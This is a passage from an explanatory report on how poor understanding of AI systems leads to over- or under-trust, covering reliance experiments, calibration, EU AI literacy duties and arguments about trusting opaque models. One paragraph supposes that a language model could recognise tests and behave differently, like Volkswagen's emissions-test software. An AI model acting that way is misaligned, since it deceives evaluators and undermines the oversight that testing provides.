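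A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, to check whether one reading session could change anyone's views at all. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society. They also became less confident in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions on safety testing were different before and after the reading. They did not become more likely to think that AI would replace human workers.

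The experiment is good evidence that a single exposure to human-like wording has little effect. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which human-like or trust-related wording had no overall effect on people's judgements of AI products. They caution that repeated exposure might have a larger effect, and that small effects could matter across a population.

The results do not show whether describing language models as mysterious affects people, because both versions of the language-model text did so. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other said the same of "the mechanisms behind them". To test the effect of that message, researchers would need to remove it from one version or replace it with an explanation of what people do understand. They would also need to measure trust in a model's answers, which was not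 among the 13 outcomes.

### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to the message in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes and began with the same introduction to how models learn from data. One explained how a model generates text, another described the tasks that models are good for, and the third presented models as possible social companions.

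Participants rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the other groups. It also raised the average for emotional capacities to 2.2, compared with 1.6, but even people who watched it mostly did not think that models have feelings. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these ratings.

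People who watched the companion video reported less trust in a model's output than those who watched the tool video (4.3 versus 4.8 out of 7), and the other two groups were in between. If thinking a model had a mind made people trust it more, the companion video should have increased trust, so seeing a model as more like a person is evidently different from trusting what it writes.

The comparison between the machine video and no video is a small test of teaching. Its advantage over the studies by Tully and colleagues is that people were randomly assigned to learn about the mechanism. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (5.0 versus 4.5), although Tully and colleagues had warned that explaining how AI works might make it less appealing. The video's viewers were also more confident that they could get a model to do what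 they wanted.

This doesn't refute the warning, because Chen and colleagues did not measure literacy, awe or perceived magic, and a few minutes of video may teach very little. Tully and colleagues also think literacy is hard to change quickly. But other work also suggests that an explanation need not put people off. Tully and colleagues cite research in which customers denied a service by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they received an explanation of the algorithm's overall goal. In their own supplementary study, they encouraged people to base their choices on capability and efficiency, and the link between low literacy and receptivity seemed to weaken, though the evidence was tentative.

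A little information can also make people surer of an opinion without improving it. People who had watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings of a model's mental capacities than people who had watched none (4.9 versus 4.5), but the two groups' average ratings barely differed.

### Whether the videos changed reliance

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested the videos on another 604 people and also measured reliance. Participants watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for example by stating that diving there is possible and then that the authorities have banned it.

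Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75 percent of the time, and this hardly varied with the video they had watched. They did not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. They agreed with 80 percent of Theta's wrong answers and 71 percent of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did notice contradictions. Across all groups, they agreed with 85 percent of consistent answers and 62 percent of inconsistent ones.

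The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who had watched it agreed with 87 percent of Theta's consistent answers but only 57 percent of its inconsistent ones. They accepted the consistent answers about as often as everyone else did, so they had not become suspicious of Theta in general. They seem to have paid closer attention to what they were reading.

This is the most encouraging result for teaching, but it is not yet evidence of calibrated trust. Contradictions were equally common in Theta's right and wrong answers, so a person who rejected every contradictory answer would have avoided some mistakes and made just as many new ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction may be a better sign that an answer is wrong. But many wrong answers contain no contradiction, and the machine video did not make people more wary of those.

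Using Theta also changed some people's opinions of language models. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who rated models' mental capacities after answering the questions gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them before (an average of 5.4 versus 5.8 for the companion video). Seeing a model's mistakes may correct an inflated impression of it, although Theta made far more mistakes than a current chatbot would on most factual questions.

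### The duty to teach in EU law

Employers in the European Union have a legal duty to promote AI literacy, but lawmakers weakened this duty in 2026. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act had required companies that provide AI systems, or use them in their work, to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission said companies should consider people's technical knowledge and experience, and the setting in which they would use the system. The law defines literacy more broadly than a test score, to include the skills to make informed decisions about using AI.

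The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, replaced the duty to ensure AI literacy with a duty to take measures that support its development. According to its preamble, a strict obligation would not suit every kind of company and would create extra work, particularly for smaller ones. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Companies no longer have to guarantee that each employee reaches a certain level of literacy, as the learning platform AI Campus notes in *EU AI Act* (2026).

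*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission had proposed to remove the duty and leave the encouragement of AI literacy to itself and the member states, but the European Parliament rejected that plan in March 2026. It adds that the Commission must now publish practical examples of how companies can comply.

The duty covers employees and others who operate AI systems on a company's behalf, but not its customers. A bank with a chatbot on its website, for example, must support the AI literacy of the staff who run it, but not of the people who ask it about mortgages. The content of the training also matters. People who watched Chen and colleagues' tool video felt more confident about using language models than people who watched nothing, but only the machine video made people noticeably more careful with answers that contradicted themselves.

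## How poor understanding leads to too much or too little trust

A contradiction is one of the few warning signs that a chatbot's user can spot without already knowing the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together cannot follow the calculation behind the reply, so they have to judge it by how well it reads, how sure it sounds, and whether the chatbot was right last time. Judging replies this way can lead people to accept wrong answers or reject good ones.

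Research on these judgements is relevant to the last step from size to trust, where people who do not understand a system trust it more or less than it deserves. Most studies compare people's expectations of a system with its accuracy. Few examine whether people find the system magical, and the main experiments did not vary what people knew about its size.

### What people judge by

Economists call a car repair a credence good because most customers cannot tell how good the work was, even afterwards. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), an essay on chatbots as advisers, describes research by Biermann and colleagues that treats algorithmic advice the same way. Users cannot observe the quality of the advice, so they judge it by its fluent language, confident tone and professional-looking design.

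Fluency is a reasonable sign of knowledge in people, since someone who writes clearly about kidney disease has usually studied it. But a language model's wrong answers can be as clear as its right ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the problem got worse when chatbots began to replace search engines. A search engine returns several documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer, and users can feel they have evaluated that answer simply because they have it. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies less when chatbots link to their sources and people open the links.

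People also judge an AI system by what a human with the same skill could do. According to *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises claims about general AI, people tend to explain an opaque technology's behaviour by what they know best, their own experience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fluent conversation makes this habit hard to resist. Anyone who can solve university physics problems can nearly always count the mugs on a table, so a user may assume that a chatbot that solves such problems can count the mugs too.

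### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user's over-reliance rate is the share of the 20 wrong answers they accept, and their under-reliance rate is the share of the 80 right answers they reject. Suppose also that a user who rejects an answer finds the correct answer half the time.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate | Correct in the end |
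|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% | 74 |
| Accepts 80 answers with good judgement | 76 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 86 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50 |

Two of these users each accept 80 answers, which matches the system's accuracy, but one ends up with 12 more correct answers than the other. Counting only acceptances would not reveal this difference. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people who used the fictional model Theta had an over-reliance rate of 80 percent and an under-reliance rate of 29 percent. They resembled the user who accepts answers at random, although Theta was right only half the time.

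A user who cannot tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones does best here by accepting every answer, because the system is right more often than the user is. Rejecting every answer is by far the worst policy. This comparison changes if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as it might with medicines.

### What a model's confidence is and what users think it is

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, which is often a fair guide to whether its answer is correct, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how much of this information reaches users.

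In the first experiment, 122 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia.

To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If users are 90 percent sure of a group of answers but only 60 percent of those answers are right, the gap is 30 points. The average gap, weighted by group size, was much bigger for users than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, users were mostly too confident.

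They also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, but users' ratings scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words, and its short ones 34.

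People would probably overestimate the models less in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions with a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. A participant used to a chatbot that is nearly always right would have overestimated them for that reason alone. Participants' trouble telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way, because it does not depend on how accurate they expect a model to be on average.

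People chose the model's answer in 82 percent of the multiple-choice responses. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so this was not necessarily over-reliance. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model's answers to the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues also simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence by selecting responses in which the two already agreed. Users' calibration and discrimination both improved. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because users who could tell that an answer was doubtful still didn't know a better one.

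This remedy depends on models estimating their own accuracy well, which newer models do not always do. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions about future science, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 2 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but at least 20 points for the other models. When judging whether an advance was feasible, every model was overconfident, with gaps of 16 to 31 points.

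In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and separately rated the difficulty of each task. Their ratings correctly identified the hardest tasks but were otherwise barely related to whether the models succeeded. A misleading detail in the question lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drops on tasks the models had rated as easier.

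### Expecting one success to predict the next

Users also learn from experience, but they see only a few of the things a model can do and have to guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

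For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's expectations for the other. Hardly anyone would expect a model to be good at arithmetic because it had correctly answered a question about a television sitcom. Wrong answers tended to have more effect than right ones. A program trained on the survey predicted a 46 percent chance that someone would change their mind after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour lowered expectations for a hard chemistry question, while a right answer made little difference.

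Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted beliefs with how eight models actually performed. Llama 2 70B, for instance, correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football team but failed on an almost identical problem. People who had seen it solve the first problem expected it to solve the second.

How much such misjudgements matter depends on the stakes. Suppose a user gains 1 unit from acting on a right answer and loses α units from acting on a wrong one. If they think the answer is right with probability b, acting on it pays when

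b > α(1 − b), or b > α / (1 + α)

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, α is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. If the harm is 99 times as large as the good, the threshold is 99 percent. Of the eight models, people's predicted beliefs suited GPT-4 best at the 50 percent threshold and worst at the 99 percent threshold. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the smaller models, but people were less likely to expect the ones it made.

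This result is weaker than its frequent use as a warning about larger models suggests. At the 99 percent threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379, only slightly below the best model's 0.392, and the beliefs came from the trained program rather than from people using those models.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) attribute many of these errors to human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder.

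In a follow-up, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI. Humans solved 78 percent of easy problems and 23 percent of hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was therefore to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would solve 72 percent overall, compared with 66 percent if the AI handled everything.

For half of the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. The others saw it described as a neutral "black box". After 60 choices, 34 percent of the human-like AI group wanted to give it everything, compared with 15 percent of the black box group. In the human-like AI group, 55 percent found the best policy, compared with 73 percent in the black box group.

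This finding is some evidence against the idea that opacity itself causes overtrust. Calling the system a black box seems to have helped people, presumably because they stopped guessing what it could do based on human abilities and watched its results instead. But the groups were small, and the descriptions differed in several ways.

People project their own choices onto AI, as well as their sense of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what an AI would choose in economic problems, and their predictions tended to follow the choices they had made themselves.

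### Errors in unexpected places

A system with a known weak spot can be safe to use, because people can avoid that spot. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of tasks in which 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families never failed. People had estimated the difficulty of the tasks, which covered addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a timetable.

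The models did worse on tasks that people found harder, so human expectations were somewhat useful. But the models also made mistakes on very easy tasks, and newer versions improved mainly on the harder ones. A user who had seen a model correctly add two 50-digit numbers might reasonably stop checking its sums and then miss an error in 3,913 + 92.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the models' responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no real answer). Early models often avoided questions, if only by producing irrelevant text. As developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions, the share of correct answers rose, but plausible wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant ones. Size can therefore contribute to overtrust even among people who have never thought about parameters, because a larger model's failures are harder to notice.

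People did not make up for this by checking the answers. In a second study, participants judged whether models' answers were right. They accepted few wrong answers on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify, but accepted more on other tasks. The study excluded models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures from newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but these examples cannot show how common such failures are.

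The models of late 2026 are far more accurate, but they still make errors on some surprising tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy. In one task, the model had to look at a picture and count the mugs with no steam rising from them. The researchers selected tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results don't measure error rates in everyday use.

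The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. Individual people, working with pen and paper, got 90.8 percent of the original questions right. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, each tried four times, and GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 tries right in 92.4 percent of groups. If its failures had been random, it would have done so in only about 70 percent of groups, so the failures must have clustered on particular questions.

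The questions a model fails mostly look like the ones it gets right, so it is hard for users to learn to avoid them. When one of the top 12 models failed a question in a group of four variants, it usually got the other three right on every try. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and did well on the others.

How hard people found a type of task was also a poor guide to how well the models did on it. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. This is nearly the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found, perhaps because they compared easy and hard versions of the same task, whereas Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of task. How Kelly and colleagues chose their questions may also have exaggerated the contrast.

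Other tests support the same conclusion, although stronger models have appeared since. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Claude Fable 5 solved 3, despite its excellent results in programming, and people solved 96 percent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that GPT-5's success rate on one type of instruction fell from 96 to 88 percent when it had to handle a set of slightly different versions, while the smaller Qwen3-32B's fell from 83 to 40 percent.

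Developers may not hear about such errors from users. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model found a failure in 63 percent of the conversations, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some users had accepted a confident wrong answer. Others may have noticed the problem and left, since most of the conversations contained a single message. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in about half of the failures.

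Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. These models failed much less often. Most of the remaining failures again drew no complaint, which is to be expected because the users had no chance to reply.

### The feeling of understanding

People can misjudge a system because it baffles them, but also because they wrongly think they understand it. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out, step by step, how each device works, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

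People can use a zip every day without having to explain how it works, so nothing exposes the gap in their knowledge. Similarly, someone who has heard that a chatbot predicts the next word may feel they understand it until a friend asks how predicting words lets it translate a lease.

Michael Chromik and colleagues tested this illusion on AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). Non-specialists saw explanations of a system's individual predictions, then felt they understood the system less well once the researchers examined their understanding. This suggests that the illusion extends to AI, at least when people have just received an explanation.

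According to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), even an accurate explanatory video can make learners overestimate what they know, though exercises after the video may correct this. The videos that Chen and colleagues tested also made people surer of their opinions about language models.

The illusion of understanding makes mystification less likely, since a person who feels they understand a chatbot is unlikely to call it magical. Both could lead to overtrust, but the illusion does not necessarily do so, because someone may overestimate how well they understand a chatbot's workings and still know from experience that it gets train times wrong.

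### Distrust after a mistake

People who cannot see how a system works may also abandon it too soon. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

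Other experiments found the opposite. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could explain both results, because people overrate an algorithm when it succeeds at a task humans find hard and underrate it when it fails at one they find easy.

Researchers tested the effect of failure with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dewey was mostly accurate but sometimes answered the wrong question. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

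The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some participants saw mistakes that a person might make, and the rest saw stranger ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75 percent larger after the strange mistakes. Participants could also choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49 percent of those who had seen plausible mistakes and 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones, but only 3.3 and 1.3 percent, respectively, went on to use it.

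This is the clearest evidence here that poor understanding can cause disuse. If a human adviser answered a question about car seats by naming a brand of baby food, people would doubt everything else the adviser said. A program may give the same answer simply because it measures the similarity of two texts differently from people, so the mistake is much weaker evidence about its other answers. However, the participants saw only failures. Parents who had also seen Dewey's many good answers might have been more forgiving.

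Even experts sometimes reject or misuse good advice. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received high-quality AI predictions but did not make more accurate diagnoses, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. They also cite an experiment in which management consultants did worse with GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities.

The same person may trust a system too little at one time and too much later. In a theoretical model by Dreyfuss and Raux, people who assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do are too late to adopt an improving AI, because its mistakes on tasks that humans find easy put them off. Once they adopt it, they use it for everything, including tasks that humans still do better.

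### Heavy use and low trust

Americans are using AI more while expressing unease about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. People worldwide sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, according to research that Potts and Sudhof cite.

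These figures do not conflict, because the pace of AI and the accuracy of its answers are separate questions. A person can think that companies are moving recklessly and still expect a chatbot to convert ounces to grams correctly. Someone who admires a chatbot's answers may also not want to depend on it. Bertina and Shakeri describe a study in which people rated ChatGPT's replies to 50 personal dilemmas as more helpful than those of newspaper advice columnists, yet preferred to take their own problems to a human.

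Low trust can also be enough to justify using a chatbot when its mistakes do little harm. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot's suggestions are right 70 percent of the time. If a bad idea for a birthday present does a quarter as much harm as a good one does good, the formula above gives a threshold of 20 percent, so they should ask. If a wrong answer about medicines would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good, they should not act on the reply without checking it. Each question adds one message to ChatGPT's daily total, whatever the person does with the answer.

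## When trust without understanding is justified

People take medicines, board aircraft and follow a lawyer's advice without being able to explain them, and hardly anyone thinks this foolish. Similarly, someone can check a chatbot's reply about two medicines with a pharmacist without knowing how the chatbot works. If such trust can be reasonable, a network's size is not in itself a reason to distrust its output. Judging whether size leads people to overtrust a system therefore requires some idea of how much trust the system deserves.

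People often trust things they don't understand, but in some cases experts don't understand them either. A passenger cannot explain a jet engine, but engineers can, and they use that knowledge to predict when it will fail. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. A large network is more like lithium than a jet engine, because even specialists cannot fully explain how it works.

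### Reliability in place of inspection

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this kind of trust for computer simulations. They call their theory computational reliabilism, and its main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones.
2. People can find out whether a simulation is reliable without following its steps.
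3. They can therefore be justified in believing its results even if it has too many steps for anyone to follow.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed the idea that reliability justifies belief, and used an espresso machine as an example. A good machine is likely to make another good cup even if its owner doesn't know how it works, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck and gives no reason to expect another.

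To establish that a simulation is reliable, researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. They can also see whether differently built models agree, look at how earlier simulations turned out, and ask experts. This evidence needs support of its own, forming what Durán and Formanek call a "retrospective reliability chain". For example, a simulation that uses random numbers is only as reliable as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

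AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits the theory well. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and a high share of those that researchers have compared with data are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing the next prediction. That belief depends on measurements of real proteins, so nobody has to trace the network's arithmetic to hold it.

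A high score is not always enough to justify trusting an algorithm. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 ID photos, it scored 0.954 at telling the two groups apart, where guessing would score 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. On this account, an algorithm also needs support from scientific knowledge and scrutiny by other researchers.

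The example is awkward for a theory that defines a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time, because a network that classified most new faces correctly would meet that definition. A better objection is that the network probably wouldn't classify most new faces correctly, since two sets of photos can differ in ways that have nothing to do with crime. Durán also doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photos. To see this risk, a person needs to know something about photographs and crime, but nothing about the network's parameters.

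### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medical AI in 2019. His first premise is that medicine's theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene to try to prevent it had more cancer than those who didn't take it.

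The other premise is that a less accurate system harms patients, for instance by missing illnesses. London concludes that regulators should limit each medical system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, rather than require every system to be explainable.

A well-known case tests this argument. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. London answers that the network was right about who dies under existing care, but that using it to decide who needs that care would be a mistake.

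A test against the same records would have counted the network's low risk scores for patients with asthma as a success. To discover the danger, someone had to notice how asthma affected the network's predictions, either by looking inside the network or by comparing its predictions for different patients. They also had to know enough medicine to see why the low scores were misleading.

### What a track record leaves out

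Critics of London's comparison between drugs and networks point out that the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a network may do much worse at another hospital in the same city (reviewed in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes how this can happen. One team found that its network was using the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine and not anything in the patient's body.

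Suppose a hospital takes 500 X-rays with portable machines, mostly of patients too ill to move, and 450 of these patients have pneumonia. It takes another 500 with fixed machines, and 50 of those patients have pneumonia. A network that predicted pneumonia only when it read the word "portable" would be right 900 times out of 1,000. At a hospital that used portable machines for everyone, and where half the patients had pneumonia, it would be right only half the time. *Stop comparing spells* warns that such failures can go unnoticed until they harm someone.

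Even if conditions stay the same, a system needs a long record of success when its mistakes could do serious harm. A system that is right 99 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so a developer would need about 300 tests without a mistake to be fairly confident that the system does better than 99 percent. An update may then change the system enough to require new tests.

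A system's record also describes its decisions overall, not the particular one a user faces. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with a system about a treatment. Computational reliabilism suggests that whoever is less reliable should defer, but the paper finds that this doesn't settle the matter. A doctor who is less accurate overall may still have noticed that today's X-ray belongs to a different patient. Patients are in a weaker position than doctors. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that they cannot reasonably assess a system's reliability themselves, because doing so takes statistical and technical expertise. They therefore have to rely largely on whoever tested the system.

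Tests are also less informative if a model can recognise them, as Shoshany warned in the debate about black boxes. Aspirin has the same effect in a trial as at home, but a language model responds to its input, and an artificial test question may look quite unlike a real request. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution only then, which misled testers until researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road. AI testers can likewise use realistic requests and keep monitoring a system after its release, but a model might still detect a difference that they have missed.

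Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, add the objection that language models mix sound methods with cruder shortcuts, so a model that is right today may fail without warning on a similar case tomorrow. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Some jurors know the subject and others judge witnesses by their manner, but outsiders hear only one verdict.

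A doctor with a puzzling case learns little from a model's 95 percent score on a medical benchmark, because another model with the same score might rely far more on shortcuts. The doctor can't easily check how the model did on similar cases either, because which cases count as similar depends on the disease, which the doctor is trying to identify. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor needs to know whether sound mechanisms control the answer.

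Their objection is convincing for rare cases but less so for routine ones, where thousands of past patients may resemble the next. It also sets a standard that no doctor can apply while treating a patient, and London would add that nobody can inspect the mechanisms in a doctor's head either. Queloz and Beckmann reply that people's abilities are more reliably linked, so someone who can explain a disease can usually diagnose it too. But a system that sometimes uses shortcuts may still make fewer mistakes than any alternative.

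### Models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid these problems by making high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for people to see how they reach a result. The proposal depends on the claim that such models are usually about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age.

One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff have a 1 percent chance of entering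 each of 130 answers wrongly, about 73 percent of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

The short rules may be unfair, since they predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but a judge can see that at once and object. COMPAS is harder to challenge because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if published, so it is a poor example of opacity caused by size.

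*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how a specialist named Hoadley built credit-scoring models with 27 to 36 characteristics and found that they all performed equally well on test data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by using readable models to find and correct errors in the data.

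Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. This is compatible with London's argument, which is about the harm of giving up accuracy and gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when an interpretable one is equally accurate. A company might have a reason, though. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, cites the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's point that nobody will pay for a few conditions they can apply in their head.

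The proposal is much harder to apply to language and images. Unlike a person's age, a single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, and nobody has a short list of rules for translating text. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better in computer vision, but argues that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report an attempt to do this for text. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a model with 8 billion parameters that represents its text in terms of named concepts just before it chooses its words. Users can see how much each concept contributed and turn it up or down. The model scored within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size, whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments,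 the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow with model size.

This weakens the claim that an interpretable language model must perform badly. But the Guide Labs model is 1/350 the size of Kimi K3, and only its final part is readable. Before that, an ordinary network determines which concepts apply, and some information bypasses the named concepts. A user might learn that "kidney disease" contributed to an answer without learning why the network selected that concept.

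### A proof that nobody had to read

In mathematics, people can trust an opaque system's output without a track record or a readable model. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and would take one person about 24 years to read at ten seconds per line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

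They could do so because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Suppose Lean's library contains the theorem that the square of an even number is even, and an earlier line of the proof shows that *n* is even. The kernel will then accept that *n*² is even. This check doesn't depend on why the author took that step or how the proof as a whole works.

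Checking a formal proof is far quicker than writing one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about sphere packing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than 28 minutes.

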